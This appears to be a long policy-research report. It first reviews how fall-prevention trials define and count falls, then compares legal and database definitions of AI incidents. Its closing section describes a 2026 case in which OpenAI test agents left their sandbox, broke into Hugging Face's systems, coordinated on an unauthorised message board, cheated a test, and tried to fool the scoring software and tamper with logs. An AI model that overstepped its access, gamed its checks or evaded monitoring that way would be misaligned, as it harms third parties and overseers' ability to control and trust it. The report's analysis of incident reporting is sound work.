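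*Exercise for preventing falls in older people living in the community* (Sherrington, Fairhall and colleagues, 2019) included 108 randomised trials of exercise, with 23,407 participants. The reviewers selected trials by their design, participants and type of exercise, but did not require them to use the ProFaNE definition. They used the recording rules to judge quality instead. They rated a trial as having a low risk of bias from faulty memory if participants recorded falls as they happened and sent in monthly diaries or postcards, and a high risk if researchers asked participants to remember their falls at intervals or at the end of the study.

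By this standard, 63 of the 108 trials had a low risk, 29 had a high risk, and 16 were unclear. More than a quarter of the trials used the method that ProFaNE advised against, although some predate its advice.

Sherrington and colleagues could pool fall rates from 59 trials. They found high-certainty evidence that exercise reduced the rate of falls by 23% (rate ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.83). Among 1,000 people who would otherwise have 850 falls in a year, exercise would prevent about 195.

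They also used the ProFaNE taxonomy to group similar kinds of exercise. Programmes of balance and functional exercises had a ratio of 0.76, based on 39 trials. Resistance training alone had a ratio of 1.14, but with only five small trials the interval ran from 0.67 to 1.97, so it may reduce falls or increase them. Without this grouping, a reader might have concluded from the overall figure that resistance training alone prevents falls.

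The latest Cochrane review, *Interventions for preventing falls in older people in hospitals* (McLennan, Dyer and colleagues, May 2026), included 55 trials with 104,474 participants. The reviewers pooled fall rates from 27 trials of all kinds of programmes and got a ratio of 0.85 (0.71 to 1.02). The interval includes 1, so the programmes may have had no effect overall, and they rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

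McLennan and colleagues judged each trial on nine sources of bias, seven from Cochrane's standard tool and two they added, one of which was the method of ascertaining falls. None of the nine deals specifically with the definition of a fall. Most trials had a high risk of bias on at least one item, usually because patients and staff knew who was receiving the programme. That knowledge can affect the count of falls as well as the care. Even with a shared definition, a nurse who wants a programme to succeed may be slower to report a doubtful fall on the ward that is trying it.

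### What the definition contributed

Randomised trials can tolerate considerable inconsistency in how falls are counted because each trial compares two groups that the same researchers follow in the same way. When people forget some of their falls, the ratio of the two groups' fall rates changes only if one group reports a larger share of its falls than the other, as these invented figures show.

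| | Control group | Exercise group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls that happened | 100 | 77 | 0.77 |
| Both groups report 60% | 60 | 46 | 0.77 |
| Control group reports 60%, exercise group 70% | 60 | 54 | 0.90 |

The situation in the last row could easily occur in a trial that relies on memory. People who attend a weekly class about preventing falls are regularly reminded of falls, so they may remember more of their own than the comparison group does. The trial would then understate how well the class works. Daily diaries for both groups reduce this problem, whichever definition the researchers choose.

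For the same reason, researchers can compare the effects of programmes more reliably than they can compare fall rates. In the exercise review, control groups typically had about 605 falls per 1,000 people a year in trials that did not select people at high risk, and 1,200 in trials that did. The rate ratios were much closer, at 0.74 and 0.80, and the difference between them could easily have been due to chance.

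Reviewers can assess how much trials' results differ using I², which estimates the share of the variation between them that is not due to chance. *Interventions for preventing falls in older people in care facilities* (2025), a Cochrane review of 104 trials, reports I² for both the rate of falls and the number of people who fell.

| Programme | I² for the rate of falls | I² for the number of people who fell |
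|---|---|---|
| Several measures chosen after assessing each person | 89% | 19% |
| Exercise | 84% | 37% |
| Changes to medication | 86% | 0% |
| Vitamin D | 72% | 12% |

Trial results were much more consistent for how many people fell than for how often they fell. One likely reason is that a few residents can account for a large share of a care home's falls, and staff may record some of those falls and miss others. A resident who falls nine times still counts as one person who fell, even if staff miss eight of the falls. The difference in consistency may also be partly statistical, since I² tends to be lower when individual results are less precise.

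Differences in counting do not explain all of the disagreement between trials, though. The reviewers separately analysed seven trials in which care homes adapted a programme to each resident and involved their staff. In this group, I² for the rate of falls dropped from 89% to 0%, and the rate ratio was 0.61. If inconsistent counting had caused most of the original disagreement, these seven trials should have disagreed too. However, the reviewers partly used the trial results to decide which features to look at, so new trials may not agree as closely.

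The evidence suggests that the agreed definition played a modest part in making fall studies comparable. Randomisation protects the comparison within each trial, diaries improve the record of falls, and the taxonomy helps reviewers group similar programmes. The definition mainly limits researchers' freedom to decide what counts as a fall after they have seen the data, and keeps near-falls out of the total. Excluding near-falls can matter in a single trial. Wolf and colleagues, whose 1996 count included near-falls, reported that tai chi cut the risk of multiple falls by 47.5%. Sherrington and colleagues pooled seven tai chi trials and found a 19% reduction in the rate of falls, with low certainty. The two figures measure different things, and early small trials often find large effects, so near-falls could explain only part of the gap.

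The taxonomy also has limits. The hospital review used it as a guide for grouping trials, according to Cochrane's *How effective are interventions designed to reduce falls in older people in hospitals?* But McLennan and colleagues found that programmes often did not fit clearly into one type, and they moved one trial that the 2018 version of the review had classed as "multifactorial" to the education group.

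### How the definition changes in use

Researchers can cite the ProFaNE definition and still use a different one to count falls. *Foot and ankle characteristics associated with falls in adults with established rheumatoid arthritis* (Brenton-Rule, Dalbeth and colleagues, 2016), a study of 201 patients at clinics in Auckland, attributes to ProFaNE a definition with the words "coming to rest unintentionally on the ground or other lower level". ProFaNE's 2005 wording has "unexpected" and does not mention intent.

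That difference would rarely affect the count, but Brenton-Rule and colleagues also excluded falls that resulted from "a major intrinsic event or an overwhelming hazard". They wanted to leave out falls due to fainting or an external force, which ProFaNE had deliberately kept in. They then asked the recommended question, but about the past 12 months instead of the past month. In the study, 119 patients (59%) reported at least one fall.

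Excluding falls caused by fainting may have affected one of the main findings. Patients with a history of vascular disease had about three times the odds of having fallen (odds ratio 3.22, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 8.88). The study's category of vascular disease included irregular heart rhythms, which can make people faint, so the exclusion may have hidden part of the link. The argument that randomisation makes such exclusions unnecessary does not apply here, because vascular disease was not randomly assigned.

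The 59% is also hard to compare with other results. Brenton-Rule and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 54% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis fell. Their own patients may have been frailer, or the higher figure may come from the wording, the exclusion or the year-long recall. A reader who saw only the citation of ProFaNE would have no reason to suspect the last three explanations.

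Other organisations have changed their definitions openly and for practical reasons. *Challenges in Defining and Categorizing Falls on Diverse Unit Types* (Staggs, Davidson and colleagues, 2014) describes how the US National Database of Nursing Quality Indicators, which had about 2,000 member hospitals, extended its fall measure to children's and psychiatric wards. Its old definition was "an unplanned descent to the floor", but a psychiatric patient may drop to the floor on purpose. The patient planned the descent but the staff did not, so hospitals could reasonably disagree about whether to count it.

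The team changed the wording to "a sudden, unintentional descent" and created a separate category for falls that staff suspect are deliberate. Because toddlers fall constantly while learning to walk, the team decided that hospitals should report those falls only when the child is injured. They also began counting falls in which a patient lands on another person or against a wall, after one hospital described a patient who had been hurt that way.

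These changes made sense for the hospitals but moved the database further from the ProFaNE definition, under which a patient who ends up leaning against a wall has not fallen. They could also have interrupted years of continuous data in the hospitals' own records, which is partly why Staggs and colleagues kept deliberate falls out of the total.

On causes, the team ended up close to ProFaNE's position. Staggs and colleagues doubted that hospital staff could reliably sort falls into preventable and unpreventable ones, as some researchers had proposed. Staff understandably dislike being blamed for a fall that follows a stroke, but the cause is not always so clear. If a patient with poor eyesight falls on the way to the bathroom at night, the cause could be the eyesight or the dim lighting. Calling a fall "preventable" might also expose the hospital to a lawsuit, which gives staff a reason to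 choose another label. The database already collected up to 20 pieces of information about each fall, and finding the main cause would have left staff even less time for patients. The team added one optional category for falls with a physical cause.

### Whether hospital staff agree on what a fall is

Comparisons between hospitals depend on thousands of decisions by busy staff. In *Fall Definition*, the University of Nebraska Medical Center advises hospitals that they need to agree on what counts as a fall to get a reliable count, but the Queensland video experiment suggests that agreement is far from enough.

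In that experiment, *Inconsistency in classification and reporting of in-hospital falls*, staff from seven hospitals watched the same videos. About three quarters were nurses, and most of the rest were physiotherapists or occupational therapists. Their answers varied with the hospital and type of ward they worked in, so some of the difference between two hospitals' fall rates may reflect local habits of classification. Staff were also less likely to say they would file a report when the person landed on something higher than the ground, which is where the phrase "lower level" is most ambiguous.

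As described earlier, giving staff a definition barely improved their agreement. The researchers did not test ProFaNE's definition, but they did test the World Health Organization's, which is very similar. The main difference, in the version *Beyond patient education* reproduces, is that the WHO uses "inadvertently" where ProFaNE uses "unexpected". ProFaNE's wording probably would not have improved agreement much more.

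This is consistent with the more encouraging findings from trials. A research team can telephone a participant, ask what happened and apply one rule to every case. Ward staff have to decide at the end of a shift whether an event was a fall, and they may not file a report even when they agree that it was. Hill and colleagues compared recording methods inside a randomised trial, and even there the hospitals' incident reports missed about a quarter of the known falls. A better definition would not have recovered falls that staff recognised but never reported.

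### Injurious falls

Injuries matter most to patients and health services, but researchers still count them inconsistently. Of the 16 trials in Copsey and colleagues' sample that reported injuries, seven combined all fractures. Others counted particular kinds, such as spinal or facial fractures, or added concussions, dislocations and wounds that needed stitches. ProFaNE had recommended using the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnostic codes, but none of the trials reported doing so.

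Timing may be part of the explanation, since ProFaNE's supporting review of fall definitions came out in 2006 but the one on injuries only in 2012. Copsey and colleagues also suspect that the coding was too much work. They suggest a simpler system based on symptoms and medical care, and want researchers to count head and spinal injuries as well as broken limbs.

A more basic problem is that small trials record too few fractures to detect an effect. *Fall prevention interventions for older community-dwelling adults* (Pillay, Riva and colleagues, 2021) puts the share of falls that cause a fracture at about 10%. Suppose a trial has 233 participants in two equal groups, and the control group has 850 falls per 1,000 people a year. In a year, that group would have about 99 falls and 10 fractures. If exercise reduced both by 23%, the exercise group would have about 8 fractures. No statistical test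 could reliably distinguish 10 from 8. Researchers in such a trial have good reason to count bruises and sprains too, even though this makes their results harder to combine with those of other trials.

Pillay and colleagues planned their review to inform Canadian guidance for primary care, and they accepted that trials would define injurious falls differently. They decided to take one measure from each trial, using the first available on this list:

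1. falls that led to a hospital stay
2. falls that required an emergency department visit
3. falls that required a visit to a doctor
4. any fall with an injury

This rule lets reviewers use more trials and stops them from picking whichever measure gives the best result. However, the pooled figure may combine broken hips from one trial with bruises from another. If a programme prevents minor injuries better than serious ones, the result will depend on which injuries each trial reported. The reviewers planned to analyse fractures and hip fractures separately, which should reveal some of these differences.

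Some recent trials count only falls that led to medical care. *Fall Prevention Interventions and Fracture Risk in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a systematic review, lists a 2024 trial by Phelan and colleagues that identified falls from diagnostic codes in a health plan's records, and a 2020 trial by Bhasin and colleagues that counted serious injuries requiring medical attention. Such records spare thousands of participants from keeping a diary and capture the falls that cost health services the most. But the count again depends on how easily people can see a doctor, a problem Hauer and colleagues warned about.

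The evidence on injuries in hospitals remains poor. McLennan and colleagues found in 2026 that trials generally reported fractures badly, and they rated the available evidence as very low-certainty.

Sensors and cameras could improve the record of falls by detecting those that nobody sees or that the person later forgets. But they record movement, and the ProFaNE definition also requires the event to be unexpected. A wearable sensor may register much the same movement when a man drops heavily into a low armchair as when he loses his balance and lands in it. Researchers who use these devices still need a rule for telling such events apart, and someone has to check that the software follows it.

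### The World Falls Guidelines

The largest recent attempt at agreement in the field, the World Falls Guidelines, deals more with care than with counting falls. A task force of 96 experts from 39 countries published the guidelines in 2022, with the involvement of 36 scientific and academic societies. According to *Falls prevention in community-dwelling older adults and implementation of world falls guidelines* (van der Velde, Seppala and colleagues, 2025), the guidelines advise doctors to assess each older person's risk of falling, encourage everyone to stay physically active, and offer people at high risk a combination of measures that takes account of their priorities.

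The task force was far broader than the group that met in 2005, but uptake of its guidelines has still been uneven. Van der Velde and colleagues asked co-authors in 19 countries, mostly in Europe, what had happened since publication. Finland had built the guidelines into its national recommendations, and the Netherlands was revising its own guidance one module at a time with the new advice in mind. Greece, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Turkey had neither translated nor formally adopted the guidelines. The co-authors reported what they knew about their own countries, so they may have missed local efforts.

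The British case shows again why citations are a poor guide to influence. The UK's new draft national guidance did not mention the World Falls Guidelines, but it recommended the same sequence of questions and tests of walking and balance, and much the same treatments. Its drafters may have borrowed from the guidelines or reached similar conclusions from the same evidence.

Programmes can also fail in practice even when people agree on what to do. Van der Velde and colleagues cite two large recent trials of combined programmes in the community that did not reduce falls as expected. They think this was partly because too few people took up the programmes or kept to them, and staff did not always deliver them as planned.

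## How do laws, databases and companies define an AI incident?

Every definition of a fall covers a person who trips and lands on the floor, but definitions of an AI incident disagree even on simple cases. If a user follows a chatbot's medical advice and dies, the OECD and the AI Incident Database would count the death as an incident. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, would not count a single death of this kind as a "critical safety incident", the term it uses.

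Some of these differences make sense because the definitions serve different purposes. If a database includes too many events, its readers waste a little time, but if a law covers too many, companies have to file needless reports under threat of a fine. Other differences are harder to explain this way, such as whether an event has to become public to count as an incident.

### The definitions side by side

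The table below lists the main definitions that databases and governments use, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, along with the reporting rules in the laws. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a public repository. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy California's definition. The EU's term "provider" roughly means the developer.

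| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Do near misses count? | Testing and internal use | Link to the AI system | Who reports, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" (2024) | Yes | No | Covered if harm results | Its development, use or malfunction leads to harm, even indirectly | Nobody has to |
| AI Incident Database | No | Yes | Not excluded | The system is "implicated" | Anyone may, at any time |
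| AIAAIC | No | Yes | Not excluded, but the event must become public | Not specified | Anyone may, at any time |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes | No | The duty for high-risk systems covers those on the EU market | The system leads to harm, even indirectly | Provider, within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Usually | Only some deception by a model | Internal use covered, some evaluations excluded | Harm must result from specified events, except in cases of deception | Frontier developer, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
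| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | Frontier developer, within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | Frontier developer, within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |

The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers four kinds of harm: to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legal rights, and to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to such harm.

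The EU's list is similar but mostly stricter. Harm to health, property or the environment has to be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. Breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, however, do not have to be serious. An AI system that unlawfully rejects one job applicant because of her ethnicity could cause a "serious incident", while a system that blacks out a city for an afternoon might not, if nobody is badly hurt and engineers can restore the power. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) lists the difficulty of judging seriousness uniformly among the law's main problems.

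The EU definition is also partly circular. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of the listed harms, as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025). The Act doesn't define the word "incident" on its own, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that the American state laws don't either.

The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Including alleged events suits a database that relies on news coverage, since its editors cannot investigate every claim, but some entries may turn out to be unfounded. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) also describes an "issue", which is a potential or anticipated harm, and "variants", which are similar events involving the same systems. If a driverless car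 swerves and just misses a cyclist, that near harm counts as an incident, but if a researcher shows that the car's software often fails to see cyclists at night, that is an issue.

The editors also combine reports of the same event into one incident. Krawczyk and colleagues give totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents as of March 2026. Counting each report as an incident would overstate the number of incidents about fourfold.

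AIAAIC's definition begins with a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", so an event must become public to count. If a company finds that its chatbot has leaked medical records and keeps quiet, the leak is not yet an incident. Under a similar definition of a fall, a patient would not have fallen until a nurse heard about it. Taken literally, "sudden" would also exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as years of biased lending decisions.

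Definitions also disagree about the causal link. CSET's framework for classifying AI harm requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour, while the OECD and the EU accept an indirect one. Suppose a hospital's AI tool wrongly ranks a patient as low priority, a nurse accepts the ranking, and the patient dies waiting. The OECD and EU wording clearly covers this death. Under CSET's wording, someone could argue that the nurse's decision broke the link.

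Applying the definitions to some invented cases shows how little they overlap. The last column covers all three American states.

| What happened | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU "serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user follows a chatbot's medical advice and dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user ignores the same advice | No | Perhaps, as a near harm | No | No |
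| A hiring system unlawfully rejects people because of their ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A frontier model, with no human oversight, steals $2 billion in one operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies a frontier model, and nobody gets hurt | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and nobody gets hurt | No | Perhaps, as a near harm | No | Yes, if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |

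Whether the theft of a model counts as an AI incident is unclear under three definitions, because they mainly cover harm that an AI system causes, and here the model is what was stolen.

The last row matters for converting one count into another, because the American definition of a critical safety incident includes some events that the OECD's definition of an incident excludes. A researcher therefore can't find every critical safety incident by filtering the OECD's records by severity, since those records would leave some out.

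### The four limbs of a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident by four alternatives, which lawyers call limbs:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
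4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

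A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

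Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the four limbs require actual harm, so deception is the only ground for reporting a harmless event. The harm in the second limb can be purely financial, as in the $2 billion theft, so only the first and third limbs always require somebody to be hurt or killed.

The definition therefore excludes some serious events. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the first part of the definition would require the developer to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. By then, the report would do little to prevent harm.

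The second limb also arguably excludes disasters that nobody could have foreseen, because it refers to "foreseeable" risks, although officials would presumably want to know about such disasters. The phrase "single incident" again raises the problem of counting repeated failures. If a model carried out 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether they came from one incident or 10,000.

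SB 53 contains two versions of its definition. The narrower one determines what developers have to report. The other is in the chapter that protects whistleblowers, where it helps determine which employees are protected. The first part of this version covers damage to property as well as death and injury, and the definition applies to a wider class of models.

The fourth limb is the hardest to apply because it combines several conditions. Arnold and Llerena wrote after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. They object that it may take an investigation to establish whether a model deceived anyone or whether catastrophic risk has increased, and that incident reports are supposed to supply this kind of information. A developer could honestly decide not to report an event because it doesn't yet know enough about what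 happened.

Still, this part is unusual among the legal definitions because it can require a developer to report an event that has harmed nobody. It also covers models that the developer uses only internally, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

### One definition with different deadlines

New York and Illinois adopted the four parts of California's definition almost word for word, but the three states' reporting rules make them less likely to receive the same reports.

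In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour limit, which starts when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

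Suppose a developer finds logs on 1 March 2027 in which one of its models appears to have deceived its staff. The developer has good reason to believe this was a critical safety incident, so it must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March. On 10 March, its engineers find that a software bug made the logs misleading. New York and Illinois already have a report, but California may never get one, because the developer never discovered an actual incident. Over several years, New York and Illinois could receive more reports than California even though all three use the same definition.

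An earlier version of New York's bill used the term "safety incident" for certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The earlier version required only evidence of greater risk, so a developer might have had to report some harmless events that the final law leaves out, even though the threshold for critical harm sounds higher than California's. New York's legislators made their definition consistent with California's partly by giving up this broader coverage.

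California can fine a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) up to $1 million per violation. Illinois raises the maximum to $3 million after the first violation. California also requires smaller frontier developers to report, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal where both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

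All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws and require yearly summaries without company names. California's summaries are due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028, while Illinois's first is due by January 2029. Researchers will therefore have to rely on officials' totals, without seeing how anyone applied the definition to a particular case.

### Which duties apply now

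Only some of these legal duties were in force in December 2026.

| Duty to report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but most rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet |
| California | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
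| Illinois | Begins on 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois date comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It reports that most of the law's provisions take effect then, and that the provisions on published safety frameworks and independent audits take effect later.

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for AI systems and for general-purpose models. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used to choose staff or assess credit. Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) reproduces wording that requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues give shorter deadlines of ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption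 of critical infrastructure.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main requirements for those systems will not apply to the Act's list of sensitive uses until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. But the amendment did not name Article 73 among the postponed provisions.

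Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The duty probably has little practical effect until December 2027, although a regulator could argue that it already covers a system plainly on the high-risk list.

The Omnibus also requires some providers to report to the European Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities, under a new rule reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rule applies mainly to companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, and to systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

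According to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of banks, which would report a discriminatory loan decision under the AI Act but a major computer failure under financial rules. Anyone who wants a total for AI incidents at European banks will have to combine two sets of records with different definitions.

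The duty for general-purpose models is more relevant to the leading AI companies. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* explains that providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents and the measures they take in response. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The Act uses the term "serious incident" for both duties, but its definition refers to an AI "system". A model becomes part of a system when somebody builds a product or service around it, so it is less clear how the definition applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

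The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft almost two months late, with the notice *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and asked for comments and examples. The draft does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, for which the Commission published a separate template on 4 November 2025.

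### What companies commit to disclose

Developers' own commitments could go further than the law. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But they don't have to list other events they would disclose, and they may redact trade secrets and security details.

A developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined, so a broad promise to disclose near misses would become enforceable. A cautious company lawyer might advise against making such a promise. A developer can still disclose an event without having promised to, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as disclosure stays almost entirely voluntary, open companies will attract more scrutiny than their less cooperative competitors.

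In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 9 of the code covers the reporting of serious incidents, and the Commission's November 2025 template is based on the information that the commitment requires. This gives signatories a common form for reporting to regulators but doesn't require them to tell the public what happened.

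Companies also need working definitions for internal use. Sidhu and colleagues describe how automated filters flag suspicious activity and staff then rule out false alarms and assign a severity level. No standard classification exists for this work, so one developer may open an incident for every confirmed breach of its usage policy, while another may do so only when a customer suffers a loss.

### Reporting fields

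A reporting field is a question on a form, such as when the event happened or who suffered harm. People usually answer these questions after deciding that the event counts as an incident. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, but it uses the OECD's 2024 definition of an incident. Adding a thirtieth criterion would give researchers more detail about each incident without changing the number of incidents counted.

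Forms can still show how well people find incidents. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), the draft template for high-risk systems, has fields for when an incident began and ended, when it was detected, and when the company realised it had to report it. If a model gave harmful answers for six months before anyone noticed, the start and detection dates would show this. A long gap between detection and the company's realisation would suggest that staff had trouble applying the definition or were reluctant to apply it.

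California's form can be much shorter. It only has to cover the date, a brief description, whether the incident involved internal use, and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident. In doubtful cases, developers' explanations of how they applied the definition could show what its four parts mean in practice, but the law keeps the reports confidential.

A&O Shearman reports that the EU's draft guidance emphasises alignment with the OECD's framework and its incident monitor. Shared fields would make individual reports easier to compare, but the totals would still not be comparable because the OECD counts harms that the EU does not consider serious. Conversely, if two regulators used the same definition and only one asked about severity, their totals would be comparable but only that regulator could tell how many people had died.

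### Taxonomies of cause and harm

Researchers have developed several taxonomies of incidents, and two of the main ones classify causes. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) records what the AI system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the problem. Coders can mark each answer as "known" or "potential", which helps when a news story gives few technical details. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks, records who or what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and when it happened.

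CSET's AI Harm Framework and MIT's domain taxonomy both classify harms. The CSET framework separates tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible ones, and harms that have happened from those that may happen. MIT's taxonomy has seven subject areas and 24 subdivisions.

One event can fit in all four. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which facial recognition contributed to a wrongful arrest. A coder with only that description might classify it as follows.

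| Taxonomy | Possible classification |
|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: face recognition. Potential failure: biased training data |
| MIT causal | The AI system, unintentionally, after deployment |
| CSET | Harm that has happened, with a violation of human rights |
| MIT domain | Discrimination |

Another coder might name the police officer who trusted the match as the cause, or classify the case as a technical failure instead of discrimination, but neither choice would change the number of incidents.

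Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies of AI incidents can coexist, because an engineer who wants to prevent technical faults and a civil rights group that wants to document discrimination can sort the same records differently. They argue that conflicting definitions cause problems, because a company working under two conflicting legal definitions has to satisfy both, and governments eventually have to reconcile them.

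The argument is broadly right, but it understates how hard taxonomies are to manage. Having several taxonomies is useful only if somebody fills in their categories. The AI Incident Database hosts several, and Sidhu and colleagues report that none covers all of its incidents. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records contain only basic facts. A count of incidents marked as discrimination may therefore reflect which records the coders reached. Categories also go out of date. A list of AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most recent incidents under "other".

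A taxonomy can also act as a definition. As Krawczyk and colleagues describe it, CSET's framework requires four elements before an event qualifies as an AI harm: somebody who suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link to the system's behaviour. A coder who applies this test decides which events count as AI harms as well as how to classify them. If a researcher uses only the cases that pass, the framework acts as an event definition and can conflict with other definitions in the same way.

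Conflicting definitions cause fewer problems when nobody has to satisfy both or compare their totals. For example, California's officials can look for signs of catastrophe while a public database collects everyday failures. Problems arise when a company has to report the same event under several laws, or when someone treats a low count under a narrow definition as evidence that AI systems rarely cause harm.

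## Was the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face a reportable incident?

The breach was probably not reportable in California, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law required a report. OpenAI told European regulators and the public about it anyway. Regulators and the public learned of other 2026 incidents less consistently, even when the same company and the same law were involved.

### What happened in July 2026

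OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models worked as agents inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and ran without some of the safeguards in the company's public products.

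From 8 July, some of the agents reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke into its systems to look for them. They gained control of parts of the systems and copied four private collections of code. The prototype carried out most of this activity. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

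OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

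In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting their answers, which in some cases included trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, so several earlier warning signs fell outside it.

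| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in other work reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this activity at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a security test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and take it offline |
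| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

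By its own account, OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to detect anything and two more to tell the public, so most of the delay was in detection. But Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI did, so the case doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would have gone public if nobody else had noticed.

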